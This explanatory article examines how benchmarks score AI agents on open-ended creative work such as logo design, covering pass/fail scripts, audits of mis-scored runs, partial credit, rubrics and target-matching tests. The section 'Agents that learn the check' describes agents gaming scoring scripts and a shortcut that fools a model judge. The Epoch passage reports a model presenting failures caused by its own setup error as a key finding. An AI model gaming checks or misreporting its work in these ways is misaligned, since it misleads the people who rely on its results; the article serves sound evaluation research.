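# Scoring AI agents on open-ended creative work: the limits of pass/fail tests and the use of human comparison

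## How software agents are tested, and where one benchmark gave up pass or fail

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, writing code or operating programs. Some agents work only through code and commands. A computer-use agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes, so it can operate ordinary software, including the programs that designers, video editors, 3D artists and sound engineers use in their work.

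Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure, so that different agents face the same test. Most tasks end in a deliverable, the file or files that the agent hands over as its finished work. Researchers usually score a deliverable with a pass/fail check, a script that inspects the final files or the state of the program and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it passes.

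An open-ended task, such as designing a logo, has many acceptable results, which makes it hard to score with a pass/fail check. Some evaluators therefore ask people to compare the agent's work with a professional's, but this is still rare. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 79 benchmarks for agents that do digital work and lists expert judgement as the scoring method for two of them. Nearly all the rest use programmed rules, AI models as judges, or a mix.

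*ProSoftArena* (Ai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 13 professional programs, including the drawing program Adobe Illustrator, the image editor Photoshop and the drafting program AutoCAD. A script scores almost all the tasks, but the researchers dropped it for ten creative tasks in the same software.

### What the agent receives and what it can do

Each test runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows 11 and fixed versions of all 13 programs. The agent receives the user's instruction and a screenshot. In some runs it also gets an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen with their names and positions. In others, the screenshot has a numbered label on every element the agent can click.

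The agent then picks an action. It can move the pointer, click, scroll, type, press a key combination, use the clipboard or switch to another window. It can also use WAIT to give a slow program time to respond, DONE to declare the task complete, or FAIL to declare it impossible. After each action, the agent receives a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the agent ends it or runs out of steps.

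Ai and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism in which each action changes the state of the world and the decision-maker sees only part of that state. Here, the state is everything on the virtual machine, and the agent sees a screenshot plus any extra information the testers supply. Its success rate therefore reflects both the model and the interface. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 28.9% of the benchmark's simplest tasks with screenshots alone and 45.1% when it also had the accessibility tree.

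### One test from start to finish

The shortest complete example in the benchmark asks the agent to draw a triangle in the file currently open in Illustrator. A human expert did it in three steps and ten seconds. For an agent, the test goes like this:

1. The platform restores the virtual machine from a clean snapshot, so nothing from an earlier run survives.
2. A setup script downloads an empty drawing, opens it in Illustrator, waits 35 seconds, switches to the ordinary selection tool and fits the canvas to the window.
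3. The agent acts, for at most 35 steps.
4. A closing script makes Illustrator save the drawing, copies the saved file out of the virtual machine and runs the checking function on it.

The saved file is an SVG, a text format that stores a drawing as a list of shapes with their coordinates. The supplement to the conference version prints the full checking function, which is about a dozen lines long. The function reads the corner coordinates of every polygon in the file. It returns 1, a pass, if any polygon has six numbers, which make three corners with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate each. It also returns 1 if a polygon has eight numbers and the fourth corner is within 0.1 units of the first in both directions, as happens when a file closes a triangle by repeating its starting point. Otherwise it returns 0.

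The test checks nothing else, so the triangle's size, colour and position don't affect the result, and neither does the route the agent took. An agent that fumbles through thirty steps before succeeding scores the same as one that needs three. The task was still not trivial for the models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly planned to pick the polygon tool, but it chose the wrong numbered label and selected neighbouring tools such as the ellipse and the rectangle.

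Other tasks need other functions. For some Photoshop edits, the function compares the agent's image with the expected one pixel by pixel, averages the squared differences and passes the work if that average falls under a preset threshold. For a task in the code editor VSCode, it opens the settings file and reads whether the requested theme is there. The general form stays the same. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DeskCraft*, a later benchmark of the same type, write it as $R(s_T) \in \{0,1\}$, where $s_T$ is the state of the desktop when the run ends and $R$ is the checking function. With $N$ tasks, the success rate is the average of the $N$ verdicts:

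$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Xu and colleagues describe such checks as clear and repeatable, but say they establish only the requirements their tests cover. At least two domain experts reviewed every task in *ProSoftArena*. To validate a script, an expert completed the task by hand and the team confirmed that the script gave the right score. This procedure is more likely to catch a script that rejects good work than one that accepts bad work. The reviewers also required each instruction to lead to "a unique, valid solution rather than open-ended interpretations", a rule that, read literally, would have excluded every logo brief.

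### Five levels, and how the agents did

Ai and colleagues sort professional computer work into five levels. An operation-level task uses a single function of one program, such as adjusting an image's brightness in Photoshop. A software-level task combines operations into a complete piece of work, such as drawing a standard outdoor badminton court in AutoCAD. Pipeline-level tasks use more than one program. In one, the agent totals the population of each street in the mapping program ArcGIS, exports the table and computes percentages in Excel. The creative level covers open-ended work, such as the logo. Project-level work lasts weeks or months and involves several departments. The benchmark defines this level but has no tasks for it.

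| Level | Tasks | Average steps for a human expert | Step limit for the agent | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 252 | 5.1 | 35 | 45.9% |
| Software | 164 | 20.4 | 55 | 24.4% |
| Pipeline | 10 | 86.9 | 100 | 0% |
| Creative | 10 | none given | 55 | none given |
| Project | 0 | – | – | – |

Creative work makes up 2.3% of the benchmark's 436 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in its computer-use mode, was the best agent at both the operation and the software level. On software-level tasks in art and design (Photoshop and Illustrator), it succeeded only 10.7% of the time, and no other agent did better.

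Ten pipeline tasks is a small sample. An agent that succeeds one time in five on average would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. But all sixteen combinations of model and input that the researchers tried scored zero, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The figures also changed between versions. The version that Ai and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026 has 456 tasks and a best software-level success rate of 20.6%, but the pipeline result is still a complete failure.

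All of this describes models that were available in 2025, and those models are now well out of date. Newer benchmarks have replaced the question of whether an agent can find the polygon tool with harder ones. Yuan, Zhou and Xiong (2026), in *OSWorld2.0*, gave agents long tasks in real desktop software and found that they seldom stumbled over basic mouse and keyboard control. The agents lost track of constraints and skipped checking their work. The best of them on *OSWorld2.0* at its release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and scored 54.8% with partial credit. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement put that model at 72.6% on the same benchmark, against 65.7% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. (Because full completion and partial credit can lie more than thirty points apart, the 72.6% should not be read straight against the 20.6%.)

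Scoring methods have changed less than the models they test. Wang and colleagues built 538 tasks with a strong emphasis on creative software for image and vector design, video, audio and 3D, and a script still scores each one 0 or 1. The best agent they tested, Kimi-K2.6, passed 33.8% of the standard tasks. On a subset that it attempted repeatedly, its success rate rose from 28.7% with one attempt to 45.6% when any success in six attempts counted. An agent's measured success rate therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow, even when the script's verdicts are perfectly stable.

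### What happened at the creative level

One creative task in *ProSoftArena* asks for a cute cartoon logo for a children's dental clinic. The logo should include a sun and a smile and come across as warm, friendly and happy. The agent works in the same kind of environment as in the triangle task and again produces a drawing, but the logo has no equivalent of the triangle's three corners. *ProSoftArena* acknowledges this in its appendix, calling binary success metrics "insufficient" for open-ended generation.

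They made what they call a subjective comparison instead of a check. A single figure shows agents' logos beside logos by human experts. The supplement's copy of the figure has four briefs and four columns, labelled GPT-5, Human, Claude CUA (the computer-use version of Claude) and o3 (an earlier OpenAI model). Besides the dentist, the clients are a parent company that wants a fresh apple and wellness icons, a marketing firm that wants a lion with retro lettering, and a financial technology company that wants a blue arc.

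Ai and colleagues conclude from this comparison that there is a "profound capability gap". The experts' designs were polished and structurally sound, while the agents' were often incomplete or even shapeless. They offer two causes. The agents could not manage the continuous, precise mouse dragging that drawing requires, and they had trouble turning an abstract intention, such as making a logo warm and inviting, into a concrete plan of operations in the software.

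Both causes are plausible, but the experiments do not test either. The researchers varied the agents' inputs, background knowledge and memory of past steps only on operation-level and software-level tasks. The test itself may also cause some of the trouble. The published instructions for the general-purpose models include one dragging command, which moves the pointer from its current position to a single given point. An agent can build a curve from such drags with Illustrator's pen tool, but it cannot draw one freehand. Agents are also instructed to use "as few steps as possible" and to stop as soon as the screenshot clearly shows success. This is sensible for a triangle, but no screenshot can clearly show that a logo is a success, so an agent that follows the instructions will tend to stop early. The 55-step limit is the same as for software-level tasks, which took human experts 20 steps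 on average. The paper does not report how many steps or minutes the human logos took, so readers cannot tell whether 55 steps were enough.

The human column is also open to question, because the researchers write that they created the creative tasks from existing human works. If that means they started from a finished logo and wrote the brief to match, the human design satisfies the brief automatically, and its designer may never have worked under the agents' conditions.

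Then there are the details of the judging. Neither the preprint nor the supplement reports any of the following:

- how many people compared the logos, and whether they were designers
- whether the judges knew which logo came from a person (hiding this is called blinding, and the published figure labels every column with its maker)
- what scale the judges used, if they used one
- any score, for any agent on any brief
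- whether each agent's logo came from a single run or was the pick of several, which matters because the researchers ran the general-purpose models at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run

The researchers may have had no panel and just looked at the images and written down what they saw. They give no figures for the human judgement of the logos, but they do for human help in another part of the paper. For runs in which a human expert could take over from the agent, they report interventions per task and seconds of human work. On software-level tasks in VSCode, GPT-5's success rate rose from 26.7% to 73.3% with an average of 2.9 interventions and 47.5 seconds of help.

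For the agents of 2025 the conclusion is probably right anyway, because people can tell a shapeless drawing from a finished logo without a blind panel. Once agents produce competent work, a figure like this is no longer enough, because the judgment depends on who is looking, what they know about the maker and how they weigh a charming smile against a clumsy sun. The figure also cannot show how much better one agent is than another, or whether next year's model has closed half the gap.

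Two questions remain open. One is why no script could score the dentist's logo when a dozen lines of code could check the triangle in the same program. The other is what the researchers would have had to add to their side-by-side figure for its result to count as a measurement.

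## Why a pass/fail check breaks down on open-ended work

Whoever writes a pass/fail check has to draw a line in advance around a set of files, $C$, so that

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the checking function and $s$ is the final state, usually a saved file. There is also a second set, $A$, which contains the files that the person who ordered the work would accept. The check is right when $C$ and $A$ coincide. A file in $A$ but outside $C$ is good work that fails, and a file in $C$ but outside $A$ is bad work that passes.

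This setup assumes that somebody can describe $A$ before seeing any of the work. That is easy for the triangle but nearly impossible for the children's dentist who wants a warm, happy logo with a sun and a smile, because a client hires a designer partly to get an idea that the client has not had. The setup also assumes that every file is clearly inside or outside $A$.

The line between pass and fail can be unclear even for simple tasks. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that has to find out where the AI conference NeurIPS is meeting in 2025. It is unclear whether the agent has succeeded if it leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City. They also reviewed 30 web tasks that another project's human annotators had marked as successes, and judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines.

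### What a script can settle

Pass/fail scoring is popular because a script, once written, takes almost no resources to run, and anyone who disputes a score can read the code and run it again. *GameEngineBench* (2026) sets programming tasks in a networked game engine and counts a task as solved only if the agent's project builds and passes every hidden test. Regrading all 1,210 submissions reproduced every verdict, a consistency that human judges are unlikely to match. *MacAgentBench* (2026) avoids AI judges to keep its scores reproducible. Each check reads a value from the Mac, such as a file's contents or an audio setting, and compares it with the expected one. The 676 tasks share 156 reading functions, which keeps the programming work manageable.

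Scripts can also check files made in creative software. Wang and colleagues extract structured data from the project files of video, audio and 3D programs and apply rules to it. An AI model drafts the checking functions, and a person and a model then review them. The scripts in *A Decade in a Day* (2026) check saved files from Inkscape, a free drawing program, and Blender, a 3D program. Because the scripts use only the file, not the interface, the same task works across releases of the software.

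Pass/fail checks can cover much of the dentist's order. A script can confirm that the file opens, is a vector drawing rather than a pasted photograph, has the requested size, and includes the clinic's name, spelled correctly. It can also compute the contrast between the lettering and the background and flag text that is too faint to read. A design that misspells the client's name fails, even if the drawing is charming. Problems arise when someone tries to turn the rest of the brief into pass/fail conditions.

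### Good work that fails

The crudest check would compare the agent's logo with the human designer's. *ProSoftArena* does this pixel by pixel for some Photoshop edits, which makes sense because setting a photo's brightness to 20 has one right result. But a good logo with the sun on the left would fail this check if the designer had put the sun on the right.

Looser conditions reduce the problem but don't remove it. A script that checks for a yellow circle will reject an orange half-disc rising behind a tooth. Even the triangle check searches the file only for polygons, so a valid triangle stored as a general path scores 0.

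Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such errors occur on more ordinary computer tasks. They took 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and checked whether the agent had really failed in each one. The runs included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. A reviewer could label a run as a genuine failure, good work that the checker had rejected, an attempt at a broken task that nobody could have completed, or unclear.

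Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. The human labels were final for these runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

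| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Final state of the machine and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | Answer text, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
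| WorkArena (business records) | Fields in the records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions for the open web) | Match with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Of the runs marked as failures, 10.7% were good work and another 4.7% were broken tasks. Five runs remained unclear. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the text matching rejected its answer. Most of OSWorld's wrong verdicts involved valid solutions that its scripts did not cover. One of its broken tasks required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. The AssistantBench tasks broke because search engines had stopped working or required visitors to prove they were human. WorkArena had no errors, probably because a field in a business record usually has one right value, but with only 24 runs, its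 true error rate could still be as high as about one in seven.

The 15.3% figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and it varies by reviewer. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers labelled, which were deliberately chosen to be hard, one human group marked 20.2% of the verdicts as wrong, the other human group and GPT-5.5 each marked 13.5%, and Claude marked 7.7%. The results also depend on what evidence the reviewers see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of cases of rejected good work that GPT-5.5 found fell from 14 to 8, and the number Claude found fell from 10 to 6.

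Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit gives no rate for wrong passes, as they acknowledge. The audit therefore can't be used to correct published scores, or to tell whether these benchmarks understate or overstate what agents can do. Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate of 30%, and 10.7% of its failures are really good work. Counting those as successes would raise the rate to about 37.5%. But if a quarter of the passes were also wrong, the two errors would cancel out and the rate would still be about 30%.

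The audit also included no creative software. Its tasks had comparatively definite outcomes, yet about one in ten of the results marked as failures was good work. The share is probably at least as high for logos.

### Bad work that passes

A script usually tests conditions that good work has to meet, but bad work can meet them too. If the dentist's script requires a yellow circle, an upward-curving line and the clinic's name, an agent could pass by putting the circle in one corner and the curve in another, and typing the name in the default font. The triangle function has the same weakness, since it passes three corners that lie on one straight line and so don't form a triangle.

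Released benchmarks contain the same kind of gap. In *GoldiBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) read the scoring code of several benchmarks that involve image editing and found that OSWorld's checks for increasing or decreasing an image property test only the direction of the change. An agent that overshoots by a lot gets the same credit as one that changes the image by the right amount. Dong and colleagues describe another variant, in which the task prescribes a method but the check examines only the finished object, so an agent that used a forbidden method still passes.

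The frequency of wrong passes is harder to establish. Rosset and colleagues give rates for AI models that return pass/fail verdicts on web tasks, but not for scripts. On 140 runs with human labels, one widely used model judge passed 45% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and another passed 22%. Scripts make different mistakes from models, so these rates do not carry over to them. The rates do show that a benchmark people use and cite can have many wrong passes, and that finding them requires a deliberate check.

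Adding conditions to the logo script mostly trades wrong passes for wrong failures. The script could require the curve to sit inside the circle and rays to surround it, but each new condition would exclude some good logos along with the bad ones, such as a design in which the tooth itself smiles. Loosening the script has the opposite effect. A few more lines of code would reduce both kinds of error for the triangle, but not for the logo, because the shapes, colours and positions that a script can check do not determine whether a logo is any good.

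Dong and colleagues write that benchmarks measure whether an agent can operate professional software, but "almost none ask whether the profession would accept the result". A passing script is evidence that the agent met the script's conditions, but not that a design studio would send the file to a client.

### Near misses and blank pages

Even a pass/fail check that never erred would discard most of the information about a logo's quality. An agent that delivers a nearly finished logo with one crooked ray may score 0, the same as an agent that never managed to open Illustrator. *GameEngineBench* counts crashes and timeouts as failures like any other. A barely usable logo and an excellent one both score 1.

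Losing this information can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents design four logos each, and a panel marks every logo out of ten. The first agent gets 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the second gets 9, 9, 2 and 2. With a pass mark of 5, the first agent has a success rate of 100% and the second has 50%. With a pass mark of 7, the first agent drops to 0% and the second stays at 50%. The ranking depends on the evaluators' choice of pass mark, and readers normally can't tell from a published success rate that there was a choice. The triangle task doesn't have this problem because nobody has to choose a pass mark for it.

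A pass/fail check loses the most information when tasks are hard. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a large benchmark built from projects that working professionals had already completed. On its hardest tier, the agents tested fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks on average. Pass rates that close to zero can't show whether the agents differ greatly or not at all.

A pass/fail score also hides why an agent failed. Dong and colleagues diagnosed the 122 genuine failures in their audit. In 39.3% of them, the agent did not check its work or notice what was on the screen. In one case, it clicked a button labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while nothing changed. Another 35.2% came from poor planning, and only 13.9% from trouble with execution, such as hitting the wrong control. These failures need different fixes, but they all receive the same score of 0.

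### Tasks that never enter the benchmark

Benchmark builders cannot script a verdict on a logo, so they usually leave such tasks out. In *ProSoftArena*, expert reviewers had to confirm that scripts could score each task objectively, a criterion called "evaluability", and they removed tasks with ambiguous instructions or unreliable measures. This is sound practice for any single task, but across a whole benchmark it shifts the contents towards whatever is easiest to check. The results don't show this shift, because the success rate counts only the tasks that were kept.

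*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al.) admits a task only if its output allows a deterministic check or an unambiguous set of criteria. Its example of an unsuitable task is "Design an RPG game with monsters", because it "provides no objectively checkable target". A better task is to reproduce an existing game in the same game-making program, because software can then play both versions with the same inputs and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the state of events.

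The second task replaces designing a game with copying one, though it is easier to score and may well be difficult. The same change would turn the dentist's order into an instruction to redraw a finished logo from a picture. An agent could become excellent at redrawing logos and still be unable to design one that makes a children's clinic look friendly.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark tasks specify how to do the work more often than people's own requests do. Yang and colleagues collected 960 public posts from four online communities about image editing. In the two where people post pictures and ask others to edit them, 99% and 100% of the requests named no tool. (Two AI models classified the requests, and the percentages exclude requests they disagreed on. One of the two communities supplied only 38 requests.) People described the look they wanted and left the rest to the editor. In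 PSBench, a benchmark for Photoshop, 57% of the easy tasks specify both the tool and the values to enter.

Yang and colleagues looked at published results from 94 agents on OSWorld's tasks for GIMP, a free image editor. The agents succeeded on 85% of the tasks that only involved operating the interface, such as changing a setting, and on 39% of the editing tasks that named no tool. OSWorld has only 26 GIMP tasks, and the two groups differ in other ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the same agent will score higher on a benchmark with more interface tasks.

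PSBench includes vague requests, and almost none of its hard tasks name a tool. It can include them because it abandoned scripted checks and uses an AI model as the judge, though an AI judge has problems of its own.

The selection may also affect which abilities improve. Sun and colleagues argue for building more tests with verifiable answers because, once a field has a widely used one, progress there tends to speed up and deployment often follows. If they are right, work without a checkable answer will get less attention.

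### Agents that learn the check

Developers also use this kind of check to train agents. *ProSoftArena*, for example, recommends its virtual machines for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. If the score comes from a script, training pushes the agent towards $C$, the set of files that pass. It rewards files in $A$, the set that the client would accept, only when they are also in $C$.

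The easiest way to score 1 on the dentist's script above is to draw the circle and the curve and set the name in the default font. An agent that finds this solution gains nothing by making the logo charming, because the score cannot rise any further. Even without training, a developer who builds twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest success rate will favour versions whose flaws the script happens to miss.

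Yang and colleagues found a shortcut of this type in PSBench, a test of Photoshop skills, although the judge there is a model and not a script. They tested an AI image model that repaints a picture from a written instruction and never opens Photoshop. It passed 96% of the hard tasks with one judge model and 86% with another, while the benchmark's own reference results passed 97% and 93%. Nobody had trained the image model to fool the judge, so the experiment shows only that the shortcut exists. An agent under heavy training pressure would have many chances to find it.

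*GameEngineBench* hides its tests from agents, and Sun and colleagues have released only about a tenth of their tasks. This prevents agents from memorising the answers, but it helps less against a weakness that many checks share. An agent can learn from public tasks that the checks cover only the required elements, then apply that lesson to private tasks. Rosset and colleagues warn that verification errors compound for this reason, corrupting training data as well as benchmarks.

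### Which of these faults a better script would cure

Many of the wrong verdicts in the audit came from careless engineering. Dong and colleagues' main rule for scoring is that a check should test exactly what the task statement declares. They advise benchmark builders to try each checker on valid alternative solutions and on wrong ones, and to replay a sample of tasks before release to confirm that they are solvable. A replay would have caught the missing battery. *GameEngineBench* already bases its tests on the behaviour that the task requires rather than on one reference solution. Its developers revised the tests after studying failures in trial runs, then froze them and had every agent start afresh, so no graded submission had influenced the tests. A few extra lines would fix the triangle function by making it accept paths and require some area between the corners.

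All of these repairs rely on a task statement that can be checked exactly. In the brief, the dentist asks for a logo that is warm, friendly and happy. Those words describe how people respond to the drawing, so the script will measure something else however long a programmer tests and debugs it.

Two of the other faults would remain even with a perfect script. If a programmer could encode the dentist's own opinion, a score of 0 or 1 would still lose the difference between a near miss and a blank page. Tasks like the logo would also stay out of benchmarks, or remain a small part of them, as long as every task needs a reliable script. The incentive to game the check weakens as the script gets closer to what the client wants, but a script for judging a logo does not get very close.

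Dong and colleagues want practitioners to write both the tasks and the criteria for acceptable work. For open-ended tasks, they expect scoring to move from scripts to lists of separate criteria and AI judges, which evaluators should trust only after comparing their judgments with human labels.

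## Repairs that keep a mechanical score

A script can run several small checks and report the share that passed, rather than a single pass or fail for the whole task, so that a nearly finished job scores higher than a blank page. Benchmark builders can also score work against a longer list of requirements, some of which a person has to check, or measure how far the work is from a target image they prepared in advance. None of these methods requires a person to judge which of two pieces of work is better.

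### Partial credit

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. An agent's score on one task is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of checks and $N_{\text{pass}}$ is the number that the final state passes. They report the average of $R$ over all tasks beside the ordinary success rate, which counts a task only if the work meets every required criterion.

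One task starts with an empty file in the 3D program Blender. The agent has to add an invisible placeholder object called Rig, a cube called Torso, a sphere called Head and a cylinder called Arm, then attach the torso and arm to the rig and the head to the torso. The paper lists six sample checks: one that the file exists, one that the rig exists and has the right type, one that the other three objects do too, and one for each of the three attachments. An agent that attaches the head to the rig by mistake scores five out of six, or 83%, on these checks, but the success rate counts the task as a failure.

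| Agent | Success rate | Average share of checks passed | Average share passed on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.8% | 70.7% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.3% | 59.4% | 40% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 7.8% | 31.7% | 26% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 5.7% | 27.8% | 23% |

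The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other two if every successful task contributes 100% to the average. It shows that GPT-5.4 had usually done most of the job when it failed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually had not, although their success rates are only four points apart. Partial credit can also change the ranking. Gemini-3-Flash completed more tasks than EvoCUA-8B but has a slightly lower average, although the one-point gap could easily be noise.

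An agent that averages 28% may have done less than 28% of the work. In another task, the agent opens a piano piece in the notation program MuseScore and arranges it for piano, violin, viola and cello. Two of the nine sample checks confirm that the original file still exists and that the piece still has four bars in 4/4 time. An agent that never touches the file passes both, which would give it 22% if those nine were the full set. Checks like these may account for much of the lowest averages in the table.

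Every check carries the same weight, so a requirement counts for more when more checks happen to cover it. An agent that forgets to export the finished score fails two of the sample checks, while one that gets the loudness marks wrong fails only one. The checks can also miss errors, just as a pass/fail script can. The MuseScore instructions specify every note of the cello part, but the sample checks do not test pitch and only require the whole piece to have at least 52 notes.

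Within those limits, the scripts are fairly reliable. People who reviewed 120 completed runs reached the same overall verdict as the scripts on 113 of them (94%). Agreement on the same runs was 85% before Wei and colleagues debugged the scripts. To find the bugs, they ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each script's verdict with an AI model's assessment of the same run. The two differed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of those. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of the 76. In one case, the agent had correctly tagged three images in the photo program darktable, but the script checked the wrong database file for the tags and marked four of the ten criteria as failed.

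That comparison included only tasks with outcomes a script could read. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 others because each had at least one criterion no script could fully verify, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. If that is already too hard to check, partial credit would do little to improve how the dentist's logo is scored. An agent could get full marks on everything a script can read from the file, and the score still wouldn't reflect whether the logo looks friendly.

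### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of separate requirements. Graders score each one and add up the scores. Only the addition has to be mechanical. If the graders are people, the rubric can include requirements that a script can't check, such as whether a chart makes its main point at a glance.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used rubrics to test whether AI models could do its own employees' work. It publishes the results as the Epoch Automation Reports. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round. Six models each attempted 11 tasks across graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

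*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both met an average of 65% of the rubric items Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The summary does not identify the graders or report how often they agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the 65% depends on who did the grading.

Hong and colleagues reject reading a score of 65% as a job two-thirds done, because if an employee had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch would have turned it down or sent it back for revision, so even the leaders scored zero by an all-or-nothing standard.

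They also suspect that the models earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. GPT-6 Astra could still earn rubric points for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing up a clear result, even though the output limit had caused that result.

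The graphic design example is more like the logo example. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's house style to work from, but it produced a cluttered graph with too much information to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The average also depends on which tasks stay in the set. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but if Epoch keeps doing it, the average could stay around 65% for a long time while models take over more of the work.

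In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None of them met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale.

### Why a good score can still be a bad design

Rubrics have advantages over a single verdict. Developers can see which requirements the work missed, and graders can see which item they disagree about. Evaluators also commit to a standard before anyone has seen the work, which makes it harder for a grader who dislikes a design to invent a reason for rejecting it.

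Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried rubrics and gave them up. Their benchmark consists of 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, including a good deal of design work. In early trials, detailed rubrics for individual projects often failed to capture whether an agent had completed the project. Design was a particular problem, because a deliverable "might technically satisfy rubric elements yet fail professional standards". This failure is plausible, but they noticed it while developing the benchmark and give no rate for it. They now have people judge each deliverable as a whole against the professional's.

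A typical rubric score is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the work meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it does not, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the dentist's rubric has ten items of equal weight. One logo uses a slightly wrong shade of yellow and meets the other nine. Another misspells the clinic's name and also meets the other nine. Both score 90%, but the dentist can only use the first.

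Giving some items more weight or making them compulsory would help with the spelling. Epoch in effect makes every item compulsory by counting any score below 100% as a failure, but this brings back the all-or-nothing scoring that partial credit was meant to avoid.

Neither change helps with the problem Mazeika and colleagues describe, in which the work meets every item and is still not good enough. A rubric for a chart might ask for a title, labelled axes, a source, the range of uncertainty and a comparison with last year. Each item is reasonable, but each gives the agent a reason to add something to the page. The resulting chart can pass every item and still be too crowded to read, because the fault lies in how the parts work together.

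The rubric's author could add an item saying that the chart must not look cluttered. This is sensible, and a person could score it, but it is a judgement of the whole chart. A rubric that relies heavily on such items is close to asking somebody whether the work is good. The author also has to think of each fault in advance, and although clutter is a familiar one, a logo can go wrong in ways nobody would have listed.

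### A fixed target

Yang and colleagues took a different route with *GoldiBench*. They start with a finished edit, hide the settings that produced it, and test whether an agent can reach the same look. The benchmark has 500 tasks, 100 in each of five free programs: the photo developers darktable and RawTherapee, the image editor GIMP, the drawing program Inkscape, and Blender. They built each task in four steps:

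1. An AI model receives a starting image and a library of 7 to 11 common operations. It writes down an intention, such as giving a portrait a warm, sunlit look, and an edit of one to five steps with a range for every value.
2. A script picks a value at random within each range.
3. The program applies the edit and renders the target image.
4. A series of checks removes unsuitable candidates.

Each candidate task had to pass strict checks. An attempt had to fail if it left out any step of the edit or simply shifted the average colour. Running the hidden edit at 90% or 110% of its strength had to pass, while 50% and 150% had to fail, so an agent gets no credit for merely moving in the right direction. Two AI models also had to agree that a professional might deliver the target. Only 619 of 7,093 candidates (9%) passed, and the 500 tasks come from those.

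The scoring software reads the agent's settings from the saved project and renders the image again in the same program, so an agent can't pass by pasting in the target or having an image model repaint the picture. An agent also fails if it uses a tool the task does not allow. Any permitted combination of settings can pass if the resulting picture is close enough to the target.

The software measures the distance between two images with $\Delta E$, which expresses how different two colours look to a person. Identical colours have a $\Delta E$ of 0, and by a common rule of thumb a value of around 1 is the smallest difference that people notice. Yang and colleagues use a standard version called CIEDE2000 and average it over the image. They then compare the distance that remains after the edit with the distance at the start:

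$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\Delta E(\text{result}, \text{target})}{\Delta E(\text{start}, \text{target})}$$

An attempt passes if its closeness is at least 0.75 and the remaining $\Delta E$ is no more than 4.

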